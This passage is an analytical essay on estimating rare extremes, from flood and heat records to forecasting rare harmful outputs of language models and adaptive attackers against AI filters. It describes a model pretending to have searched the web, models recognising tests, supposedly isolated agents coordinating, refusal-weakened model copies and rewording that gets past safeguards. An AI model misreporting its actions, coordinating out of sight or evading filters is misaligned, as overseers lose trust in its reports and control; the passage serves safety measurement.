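The curve in the first column fitted the gauge data very well, so the usual checks would not have revealed a problem. But 74 yearly maximums were too few to estimate ξ precisely. Its standard error is roughly 0.09, so a value of 0.2 was still plausible. If the other parameters stay the same, that value cuts the return period of 1,090 m³/s to about 30,000 years. Reporting the upper end of the interval would at least have shown how poorly the gauge record constrained estimates for such floods.

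Even a return period of 8,700 years is hard to believe for a flow that the river reached, or came close to, twice in 218 years. Vorogushyn and colleagues suspect that the record mixes different types of flood, because most yearly maximums on the Ahr come in winter but the largest floods came in summer. Small floods dominate the fitted distribution, and the floods of 1804 and 1910 both lie outside its 90 percent interval.

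The state agency's preliminary estimates of the 2021 flood's return period are much lower, at about 850 years from a single distribution and 450 to 550 years from separate summer and winter distributions. The agency assumed a peak of 1,000 m³/s and included the 2021 flood in its data, whereas Vorogushyn and colleagues excluded it. An analysis prompted by an event tends to overestimate how often such events occur if its data include that event, and to underestimate it otherwise.

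The official 100-year flood at Altenahr is now 500 m³/s, according to Stenger-Wolf, Sauter and colleagues (2026) in *Wirkanalyse und Umsetzungsbewertung einzugsgebietsweiter Retentionspotenziale für die Ahr*. This matches the estimated flow in 1910 but is only about half the flow of 2021. New bridges have to be designed for the raised official flow, according to the minutes of a Bundestag committee, *Protokoll der 48. Sitzung* (2023).

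Vorogushyn and colleagues propose basing maps of extreme floods on a 1,000-year flow and also marking the extent of the largest documented flood. The second proposal seems more useful, since their own 1,000-year estimate is far below the 2021 flood. More than half of the people killed in that flood lived in Bad Neuenahr-Ahrweiler, where the official extreme-flood map showed relatively little danger to built-up areas. *Fluvial deposits of the Ahr River reveal recurring high magnitude flood events* describes sediment from a previously unknown flood in about the 6th century.

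### The Pacific Northwest, 2021

Two weeks before the Ahr flood, the village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C. The previous Canadian record was 45.0 °C, and new national records usually exceed the old ones by a fraction of a degree. The province's coroners attributed 619 deaths to the heat.

The bound in this case was a limit estimated from data rather than a design rule. Philip and colleagues (2022), in a rapid analysis for the research group World Weather Attribution, fitted extreme value distributions to the region's yearly maximum temperatures. Such fits normally have a negative ξ and therefore an upper limit. Temperatures in June 2021 exceeded the limit estimated from earlier years, even though the analysts had let the whole distribution shift upward with global warming.

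Climate change made the heat wave much more likely, but cannot fully explain it. Philip and colleagues estimated that the same heat wave would have been about 2 °C cooler without climate change, less than half the margin by which Lytton broke the national record. They left two explanations open. The region may have had very bad luck, in which case the heat wave was roughly a 1,000-year event in today's climate. Or some process that had played little part in earlier heat waves, such as very dry soil adding to the heat, may have made such temperatures more likely than estimates based on the old data.

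A simpler part of the explanation is that fits to short records are biased toward low values, as Zeder and colleagues found. The temperatures exceeded an estimated limit, not a physical one.

British Columbia has since introduced a heat alert system with a separate level for extreme emergencies. Its 2024 building code requires new homes to have at least one living space designed to stay at or below 26 °C. Both measures help however hot it gets outside, so they don't depend on a better estimate of the maximum temperature.

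### New Orleans, 2005

Congress told the US Army Corps of Engineers to protect New Orleans against the most severe weather that was "reasonably characteristic" of the region. The Corps used a single hypothetical storm, the Standard Project Hurricane, as the bound. *The New Orleans Hurricane Protection System*, by a review panel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, describes how the Weather Bureau defined this storm in 1959 from hurricanes between 1900 and 1956. The definition had one value for central pressure, three for forward speed, three for size and two for surface wind.

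In the same years, the Weather Bureau also defined a more severe storm, with conditions that were "reasonably possible". The Corps designed for the milder one, the Standard Project Hurricane. Neither definition specifies how often such a storm would occur, and nobody worked out whether the Standard Project Hurricane was a 100-year or a 300-year storm. The Independent Levee Investigation Team's *New Orleans Levee Systems* (2006) calls this a lapse. The British phrase "reasonable worst case" and the "reasonably foreseeable" behavior in IEEE 2846 don't specify a frequency either.

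The weather agency revised the storm criteria in 1979 to account for later hurricanes, including Betsy, which had hit New Orleans in 1965. The Corps had already designed two of its three systems by then, and it apparently did not use the new criteria for the third.

Hurricane Katrina came ashore on August 29, 2005, with the third-lowest central pressure of any storm to reach the United States. The levees and floodwalls broke in about 50 places, and the storm damaged 169 of the 284 miles of federal defenses. About a thousand people died in Louisiana.

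Only some of this was a failure of the bound. Four floodwalls gave way before the water reached their tops, so they failed under a load they should have withstood. Others were lower than their designers intended. Structures along some canals were 1 to 2 feet too low because builders had confused two definitions of sea level, and the walls on the Industrial Canal were more than 2 feet too low, mostly because they had sunk. The equivalent in the following-distance formula is a rear car whose brakes are weaker than the value of $b_r$ in the proof, a problem that a better estimate of how hard other people brake would not fix.

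Elsewhere the surge overtopped the earth levees and eroded them until they broke. A broken levee lets in water until the levels on both sides are equal, whereas an overtopped levee that holds lets it in for a few hours.

After the storm, the Corps rebuilt the system to withstand a surge with a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year, whereas the old bound had no stated probability. It estimated the size of this surge from a large set of simulated storms, replaced many of the weaker walls and protected some levees against erosion.

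### British pandemic planning before 2020

Covid-19 killed fewer people in the UK than the British government's worst case for a pandemic allowed for. In the 2011 influenza strategy, planners drew on the influenza pandemics of the 20th century and assumed that up to half the population might fall ill and up to 2.5 percent of those people might die, or roughly 800,000 deaths. They called the combination of such high infection and death rates "relatively (but unquantifiably) improbable". By the end of 2023, the UK had recorded more than 200,000 deaths involving Covid-19.

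The UK's pandemic plan failed against Covid-19 because it was designed for influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that the country had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Planners assumed that an influenza virus would spread whatever anyone did, so they concentrated on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. They gave little thought to stopping transmission, and the government had no system ready for large-scale testing and contact tracing.

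The 2017 edition of the government's risk register had a separate entry for other new diseases, with an estimate of several thousand people with symptoms and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 exceeded that bound more than two thousandfold. Planners had evidence that the bound was too low, because the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS had already spread between countries. In 2016, British officials had even run an exercise on a MERS outbreak, which raised the questions of quarantine and contact tracing.

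The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on a single reasonable worst case and assess a wider range of scenarios. It also asked for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and the government held one in autumn 2025.

### Causes that also apply to drivers

Most of the five failures had several causes:

| Cause | Clearest case | Also a factor in |
|---|---|---|
| Record too short | 74 years of measurements on the Ahr | Fukushima, Pacific Northwest |
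| Known evidence excluded | The 15 m calculation at Fukushima | Ahr, New Orleans, British pandemic plans |
| Wrong population of events | Influenza plans for a coronavirus | Fukushima, probably the Ahr |
| Changing conditions | Global warming in the Pacific Northwest | New Orleans, where the walls sank |
| One scenario mistaken for the whole range | The Standard Project Hurricane | British pandemic plans |
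| No margin beyond the bound | Unprotected generators at Fukushima | New Orleans |

Short records are easier to extend for road traffic than for rivers. The Ahr yields only one annual maximum a year, while a fleet of cars can observe millions of encounters in a week. Three hours of video are too little, but more could have been filmed. For targets such as one failure in 100 million, however, even a large fleet may need years to collect enough data.

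Excluding known evidence is the most common cause in the table and the easiest to avoid. People seldom do it to hide the evidence. On the Ahr, the historical floods didn't fit the format of the official data series, and at Fukushima the alarming result came from a method the profession had not yet accepted. A carmaker could also exclude evidence unintentionally, for example by reusing a dataset like the one from San Jose, from which Sokolov and colleagues had removed the hardest braking as sensor noise. Crash reports can also go unused, since they belong to insurers and police forces and contain no continuous measurements.

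Sampling from the wrong population is probably harder to detect with people than with weather. Hydrologists can separate summer floods from winter ones by date, but a recording of hard braking has no label showing whether the driver was attentive, panicking or drunk.

Conditions on the road can also change faster than the climate does. New braking software can reach many cars in one update, whereas the walls in New Orleans sank over 35 years. Banks had a similar problem in 2007 and 2008, when a crisis hit and their risk models had been fitted to calm markets. Drivers and pedestrians may also change their behavior because of the self-driving car itself, a problem that has no counterpart in floods or heat waves.

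Anyone who builds an envelope from a list of situations risks mistaking one scenario for the whole range. In the IEEE 2846 scenario for following another vehicle, for instance, a designer could set the braking bound at the physical limit and still have no protection against a truck that rolls backward on a hill. A more extreme bound does not help if the list omits the dangerous quantity, just as planning for 800,000 influenza deaths did not produce a contact-tracing system.

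Like the flood defenses at Fukushima and New Orleans, an RSS gap has no built-in margin. However, exceeding its assumed bounds slightly often leads only to a low-speed collision, whereas the flood damage rose abruptly once the water passed a certain height. A small exceedance is therefore less harmful for a car at city speeds than for a seawall, but this difference shrinks on a highway or when the other person is a pedestrian.

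### What would refute a bound

These five cases are well known because they went wrong, so they don't show how often bounds fail or that engineers usually set them badly. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, but its builders had chosen ground about 14.8 m above sea level. The tsunami there reached about 13 m, and the reactors shut down safely. Few people outside the industry have heard of it. The National Academies found that American dams have rarely failed in floods beyond their design criteria.

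Setting a bound by return period also means accepting that it will sometimes be exceeded. Ludwig and colleagues use flood statistics for 355 river gauges in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Even if the 100-year flood level were estimated exactly right at every gauge, three or four gauges would record a higher flood in an average year.

But a designer could use this argument to excuse any failure. After the Japanese earthquake, seismologists argued over which failures it could excuse. In *Why Earthquake Hazard Maps Often Fail and What to Do About It* (2012), Stein, Geller and Liu pointed out that the earthquakes in China in 2008, Haiti in 2010 and Japan in 2011 had all struck areas that hazard maps showed as relatively safe. They argued that the record of past earthquakes is almost always too short and that mapmakers fill the gaps with preconceptions. They wanted mapmakers to state how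 uncertain their maps are and to test them objectively against simple alternatives, such as a map that shows the same hazard everywhere in a region.

Hanks, Beroza and Toda (2012) replied that much of the criticism was based on a misunderstanding of what a probabilistic map shows. Such a map gives the level of shaking that has a given chance of being exceeded over a given period, but doesn't predict where the next earthquake will strike. Frankel (2013), of the US Geological Survey, also defended the maps in a published comment.

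The defenders are right about single exceedances of a modest size. Suppose a map gives every town a level of shaking that has a 10 percent chance of being exceeded in 50 years. If shaking exceeds that level in one town, the map is barely less credible. If it does so in 300 of 1,000 towns over that period, when the map implies about 100, that is strong evidence against the map, but only if the towns are independent. A single earthquake can shake hundreds of towns at once, so a fair test may need centuries of data.

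Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2016) ran a test of this kind on Japan's national earthquake hazard maps, using a 510-year record of shaking. They first compared the share of places where shaking exceeded the mapped level with the share the maps implied. The official maps did worse on this measure than a uniform map and even worse than versions with the hazard values shuffled at random. But they did better than both alternatives when the test measured how far the strongest shaking at each place differed from the mapped value. Both results can hold because a uniform map can get the total number of exceedances right by being too strict in quiet areas and too lax in dangerous ones. Similarly, a single braking bound for a whole country could be exceeded about as often as expected overall, but far too often in one city.

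One very large exceedance can show that a bound was wrong much sooner than a count of exceedances can. The curve fitted to the Ahr gauge gave a flood of 1,090 m³/s a return period of more than 100 million years. If 10,000 rivers each had a correct curve, a flood that rare would happen on one of them about once in 10,000 years. Bad luck is therefore not a credible explanation for the flood, even allowing for all the other rivers where nothing unusual happened. It is a more plausible explanation for the Pacific Northwest heat wave under the later estimate, since a 1,000-year heat wave should occur somewhere in the world every few years. Bad luck cannot explain a day hotter than the fitted upper limit, because a correct limit would never be exceeded.

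Existing evidence can refute some bounds before an event exceeds them. The 3.1 m tsunami bound at Fukushima assumed that no great earthquake would happen just offshore, an assumption that the earthquakes in Chile and Alaska had already made doubtful. On the Ahr, a flood mark from 1804 contradicted the official flood curve from the start. An assessor can look for similar evidence against a bound on driver behavior before a crash occurs.

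A bound without a stated rate is the hardest to refute. No number of hurricanes could have contradicted the claim that one particular storm was "reasonably characteristic" of the Gulf Coast. Stein and colleagues also object to redrawing a map after each disaster and treating the new version as tested. Officials chose the Ahr's new 100-year flood of 500 m³/s after seeing the 2021 flood, so that flood cannot fairly test it. A fair test needs future floods, and because each year adds only one annual maximum, collecting enough of them will take generations. The robotaxi fleet in the earlier example would encounter about 1.3 exceedances of its braking bound a week if the bound were right, so a serious error in the rate could show up within months.

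## Forecasting rare language-model failures from small tests

A language model accumulates exposure much faster than a fleet of cars does. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a popular model answers billions a day. If a model passes all 1,000 queries in a test, the rule of three shows only that its failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent. At a billion queries a day, that would allow nearly 3 million failures daily. Since 2025, researchers have adapted the statistics of extremes and other rare-event methods to learn more from such tests.

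### A failure probability for each query

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce 999 refusals and one dangerous answer. A test that samples one answer per query will probably record a pass for this query, as it would for one that never fails. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the behavior being tested for. They then forecast a return level, $Q_p(n)$, which is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. The return period $n$ is counted in queries.

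The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of test queries and estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms. However high an extrapolated score is, it converts back into a probability below 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, calculate the share $S$ of test queries that score at least as high, and fit the straight line $\log S = a\psi + b$. The slope $a$ is negative because high scores are rare.
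4. Extend the line to the score $Q_\psi(n)$ that only one query in $n$ exceeds.

At that score, $S$ is $1/n$, so

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q_\psi(n) + b$$

Since $\log(1/n) = -\log n$, solving for the score and converting it back gives

$$Q_\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

The published formula has $\log n - b$ where it should have $\log n + b$.

As an invented example, suppose a line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries implies that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Then $a$ is about −8.0 and $b$ about −22.4. Every tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's probability by three quarters. The forecast probability is 2 percent for the worst query in 100,000 and 29 percent for the worst in a billion. With the misprinted sign, the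 formula would give 97 percent for the worst query in 1,000 instead of 0.1 percent.

Anthropic, the AI company where most of the authors worked, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and the method could miss a similar change in a model's behavior.

A straight line here means a shape parameter ξ of zero. Jones and colleagues motivate this by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training, but the limit theorems allow other shapes. The next table keeps the example's one-in-100 level and scale and changes only ξ:

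| Number of queries | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.13% |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | 2% | 7% |
| 1 billion | 3% | 29% | 94% |

A test of 1,000 queries could hardly distinguish the three tails. Even if ξ is exactly zero, a slope estimated from ten scores has a standard error of about 32 percent. At a billion queries, that error alone gives forecasts ranging from about 10 to 52 percent. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals with their forecasts and list such intervals as future work.

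### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which implies a log-normal distribution for the elicitation probabilities.

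| Forecast of the worst query | Straight-line fit | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Same error as a factor | About 50 | About 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. A developer would not know in advance which group a forecast belonged to. In larger tests of 1,000 queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 powers of ten.

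The straight-line fit beat the baseline by a wider margin when forecasting how many queries would exceed a set elicitation probability, such as 50 percent. Its forecasts missed by an average factor of about 6, compared with about 4,500 for the baseline. Ordinary queries determine the shape of the baseline's tail, which is the same fault that results from setting a threshold too low for braking data.

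For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which takes a single pass through the model. Real users could get the same information in other wordings, so in a smaller test they sampled each query 100 to 500 times and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere in the answer. The forecasts for the worst query were off by an average factor of about 1.5, and in 75 percent of cases they were correct about whether its elicitation probability would exceed 50 percent.

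These error rates come from tests on versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 and may not apply to newer models. The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect that forecasting for billions of queries would need only "slightly more extrapolation", but in the table above, the uncertainty grows from moderate at 100,000 queries to very large at a billion.

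### Setting a usage limit or a filter

A developer can forecast the number of dangerous answers by adding up elicitation probabilities. If the line in the invented example describes all queries, not only the ten highest scores, the average elicitation probability is about 7.7 in a million. A trial release could then answer about 6,600 queries before the chance of at least one dangerous answer reached 5 percent. The developer could stop there, add the new queries to the data and calculate a new limit. Jones and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring, using forecasts to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk.

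The limit depends on the accuracy of the forecast. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer, they were off by an average factor of about 20. An error of that size would move the limit of 6,600 to about 330 or 130,000, so a cautious developer would choose a limit near 330.

A service that handles 100 million requests a day can't stop after a few thousand, so it needs a filter. At the same average probability, the model would produce about 770 dangerous answers a day. To let through no more than one a day, the filter can miss at most one in 770. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence requires testing the filter on about 2,300 dangerous answers typical of the model and finding that it catches them all.

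Most filters give each answer a risk score and block those above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the developer can treat the model and the filter as one system:

1. For each test query and each possible threshold, estimate the chance that the model produces a dangerous answer and the filter lets it through.
2. Use these probabilities to forecast the daily number of dangerous answers that reach users.
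3. Choose the most permissive threshold at which the upper end of the forecast still meets the target.

A stricter threshold would block more harmless answers, just as a higher braking bound keeps cars further apart. Testing the model and filter together also matters because their failures may be related. An unusual phrasing that gets past the model's training may get past the filter too.

In this example, about 60 percent of the expected dangerous answers come from queries no rarer than one in 1,000, which a modest test can include. The far tail therefore affects the daily total less than it affects the forecast for the single worst query. The worst query matters more if someone can find it and send it repeatedly. If it has a 2 percent chance of eliciting a dangerous answer, about 34 attempts would give an even chance of at least one, so a service may also need to limit repeated requests.

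### Sampling an unsafe copy of the model

Estimating small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but taking only a few samples can make a model look safer than it is. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6 percent of the requests produced something harmful. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74 percent had produced a harmful answer at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

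Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, the method that made simulated crashes common and then corrected for it. They create an unsafe copy of the model by weakening the internal activity associated with refusals, sample answers from the copy, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it. To keep the copy close to the original, they can blend the two models' word choices or switch to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000.

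These estimates were checked against 10,000 direct samples per query, which can't confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are much lower, including one of 5 in a trillion. If the unsafe copy seldom produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, such an estimate could be far too low with no sign of error. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually don't have.

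Small changes in wording greatly affected the estimated risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent. Direct sampling of a subset confirmed the general pattern. With 100 samples each, 11 percent of the original requests produced a harmful answer from this model, compared with 61 percent of their riskiest paraphrases. Testing only one wording of each request therefore provides little information about what users will encounter.

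To forecast the risk of unseen queries, Angell and colleagues divided the paraphrases at random, with 30 percent for estimation and 70 percent for testing. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is no higher than $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

The forecasts matched the test data well, but the test was easy because most of the original requests had paraphrases in both groups, so the new queries closely resembled the old ones. Angell and colleagues also took $F$ directly from the sample without fitting a tail. If no query in the sample exceeds $\tau$, this method forecasts zero risk for any number of future queries. Their efficient estimates would be more useful as input for the method of Jones and colleagues, a combination that Angell and colleagues suggest.

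### Testing models from the outside

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only a model's answers. The researchers looked for two failures that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. They used subset simulation, which reaches rare cases in stages by slightly varying the most extreme cases found so far.

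Making small random changes is easy with numbers but hard with text, so Eshra and colleagues draw random numbers and convert them into 40-token prompts. The conversion uses a second, smaller language model's numerical representation of its vocabulary, and the prompts need not make sense. A small change in the numbers produces a similar prompt, and every prompt has a definite probability.

The method can produce an estimate from as few as 200 prompts, but only for common failures. If at least 20 of the first 200 answers show the behavior, Eshra and colleagues stop and report the simple proportion. This happened in 16 of the 40 combinations of open model, prompt source and behavior. Rarer failures took 1,900 to 3,700 prompts. They used 3,700 prompts to estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort has a probability of about 1 in 3,000 of giving an overlong answer. Ordinary sampling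 with as many prompts would have produced about one such answer, too few for a useful estimate.

The estimates depend heavily on the source of the prompts. When Eshra and colleagues changed the model that supplied the vocabulary, the estimated probability of the same behavior in the same tested model changed by a factor of up to nearly 60. They therefore describe their probabilities as measures under a chosen reference distribution, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". A developer can use these probabilities to compare models on the same prompts, but not to calculate how often a service will fail.

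Other researchers measure different probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers random queries to a model that always outputs its most likely next token, so only the query is random. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a general framework for finding and measuring unusual outputs and describes the field as "still in its infancy". Before using any of these figures, a designer has to know whether it is a share of queries, a share of answers to one query, or a share across both queries and answers.

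### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI takes its test queries from actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with conversations users had with an earlier model and remove identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next answer. Another model grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company uses the method alongside targeted tests in its safety review.

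Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested, which matters because recognizing a test could change its behavior. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labeled at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

In 13 cases, the real rate of some type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replaying conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for a test made of difficult prompts. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. But for GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that no rate would change from the previous model.

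The largest forecasting error was for a model using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, differences between old and new conversations would have caused errors of at most about 2.5-fold. An accurate forecast therefore requires a test that reproduces the software around the model as well as the queries.

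Replaying conversations involves no extrapolation, so it can't measure failures too rare to show up in the sample. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. They also calculated that an audit of about 700,000 real conversations would reliably find a new kind of misbehavior only if its rate were at least 0.00286 percent, or one in 35,000, assuming that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. At 100 million answers a day, misbehavior just below that rate would occur almost 2,900 times a day. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, which is importance sampling applied to the queries.

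Outside researchers have no access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. About 95 percent of their predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to tools and long tasks, which are rare in those older conversations.

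### Which queries a forecast describes

All these forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the test queries. The reference distribution, meaning the population from which a tester draws queries, therefore determines what the resulting probability means:

| Source of test queries | Used by | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a model writes to elicit one kind of answer | Jones and colleagues | Forecasting similar deliberate attempts |
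| Paraphrases of known harmful requests | Angell and colleagues | Measuring sensitivity to wording |
| Random 40-token prompts | Eshra and colleagues | Comparing models under identical conditions |
| Recent private conversations | Williams and colleagues | Forecasting ordinary use soon after release |
| Older public conversations | Sheahan and Carroll | Rough outside checks of ordinary chat |

A realistic forecast may need several of these sources. If a share $\pi_j$ of real queries comes from group $j$, and that group's queries produce dangerous answers at the rate $r_j$, the overall rate is

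$$r = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$$

In the filter example, the estimate of 770 dangerous answers a day applies if every request resembles the test queries. If those queries represent deliberate attempts to get such answers, and only one real request in 10,000 is such an attempt, the attempts would produce about one dangerous answer every 13 days. The developer would also have to add the failures from ordinary requests, which may each be much less likely to produce a dangerous answer but are far more numerous.

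The shares are also uncertain. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, business accounts and API access, along with users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. People with something to hide may well prefer those options, so the remaining conversations could understate both their share and their failure rate. Shares also change over time, for example when a new model attracts new uses.

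A developer can handle gradual changes by drawing fresh samples and repeating the forecast. But the formula still assumes that each group's queries are random draws from a fixed population. This assumption fails when an attacker changes the next query after seeing which earlier ones the system blocked.

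## Bounding people who adapt to the system

An adaptive adversary observes a system's defenses and changes behavior to defeat them. Drivers who brake hard aren't trying to exceed a designer's bound and usually don't know it exists, but an adaptive adversary looks for whatever the bound leaves out. Adversaries pick extreme cases on purpose, learn from failed attempts where the limit lies, and can tell others what worked. The past frequency of dangerous cases is therefore weak evidence about the future, so the defender has to base the bound on something else, such as what attackers can do or how many attempts the system allows them.

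### Attempts that improve

Suppose a dangerous request can be worded in 10,000 ways, and a filter blocks all but one. Users who choose their wording at random get through once in 10,000 requests on average. Someone who knows the right wording gets through every time, and so does everyone they tell. Someone who doesn't know it can find it within 10,000 attempts by trying each wording once. A test with random wordings would give a failure rate of 0.01 percent, which applies only to the users who choose at random.

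If every attempt succeeds independently with the same probability $p$, the earlier formula for floods applies, and the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^N$. For an attacker who learns, the probability $p_k$ changes from one attempt to the next, and the chance becomes

$$P = 1 - \prod_{k=1}^{N}(1-p_k)$$

In the table, both kinds of attacker have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding on the first attempt. In the last column, the attacker learns enough from each failure to make the next attempt 5 percent more likely to succeed than the one before. The 5 percent figure is invented.

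| Attempts | Fixed chance per attempt | Chance rising by 5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.4% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 23% |
| 120 | 1.2% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 100% |

A test with a fixed list of queries measures only the starting probability. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues have the same limitation. How quickly an attacker learns is much harder to measure, because it depends on the attacker's skill and on how much each refusal reveals.

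Attackers may also pool their attempts, and AI agents can too. In August 2026, METR, a third-party evaluator of AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated, so any calculation that treated them as independent would have been wrong.

### Certificates that leave the attacker out

Some recent defenses come with a statistical guarantee, but it usually covers only attacks like those in the test data. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, turn a general-purpose language model into a filter by writing instructions for what it should block. They set a limit of between 10 and 30 percent on the share of attacks the filter may miss, and search for instructions that let through as many harmless inputs as possible. They accept instructions only if the upper confidence bound on the share of attacks missed, calculated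 from labeled attacks, is below the limit. On separate test data, every filter they accepted stayed within its limit.

Jawad and colleagues say that the guarantee does not cover adaptive attackers or a change in the mix of attacks. As a separate check, they allowed up to 100 attempts at each attack and counted the attack as missed if any attempt got through. One filter tuned only for average performance missed 80 percent of attacks within 40 attempts, and another reached the same figure within 100. The strictest certified filter missed no more than 7 percent.

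That is far better than the formula for independent attempts predicts. This filter missed 2 percent of attacks in the main test, and at that rate, 100 independent attempts would have an 87 percent chance of at least one success. Apparently, when the filter blocked an attack, it usually blocked the variations too. But it also blocked 42 percent of harmless inputs, and the check did not include an attacker who learned from each refusal.

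Access to information can matter more than the number of attempts. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) studied language models that sort network traffic into harmless activity and several types of attack. The detector uses conformal prediction to output a set of labels that should include the right one 95 percent of the time. On one dataset, random changes to the features that attackers control reduced this rate to between 36 and 39 percent. Recalibrating on traffic with the same kind of random changes restored the rate to about 95 percent, but the sets then contained more than four of the five possible labels on average, which would hardly help an analyst.

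Li then simulated an attacker who could see the model's score and keep the most damaging of 20 changes. Coverage fell to about 88 percent for one model and to between 76 and 79 percent for another. An attacker who made the same number of tries using a substitute model's scores barely reduced coverage.

Li's other defense restricts the detector to features that the attacker cannot change. An attack therefore leaves the detector's input unchanged, and the defense does not depend on predicting the attacker's choices. In a test on a second dataset, none of 180 attempts altered the input, while the same attack reduced the coverage of a detector that used all the features from about 95 percent to less than 1 percent. The restriction lowers accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points.

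This guarantee holds no matter how clever the attacker is, but only if the list of features attackers can change is correct. When Li removed only the features that attackers control directly and kept others calculated from them, the attack again changed the input, and coverage fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Li found the calculated features by trial, so the method could miss one that did not change in the trials.

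### Whether probabilities apply to terrorists

Risk analysts had a similar argument about terrorism. In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell and colleagues defended an approach that the US Department of Homeland Security used:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attack}) \times \text{consequences}$$

They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, so assigning one to a terrorist attack is not fundamentally different from assigning one to an earthquake. This is a reasonable starting point. An analyst can be uncertain about someone's plans without believing that the person acts at random, and an agency with a limited budget has to rank threats somehow.

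*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that a terrorist may react to the analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender has prepared for them, and the bottom two because they are too likely to fail. The attacker then chooses the middle attack, which makes the ranking wrong. If the attacker instead tries whichever attack the experts rank as most likely to succeed, a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

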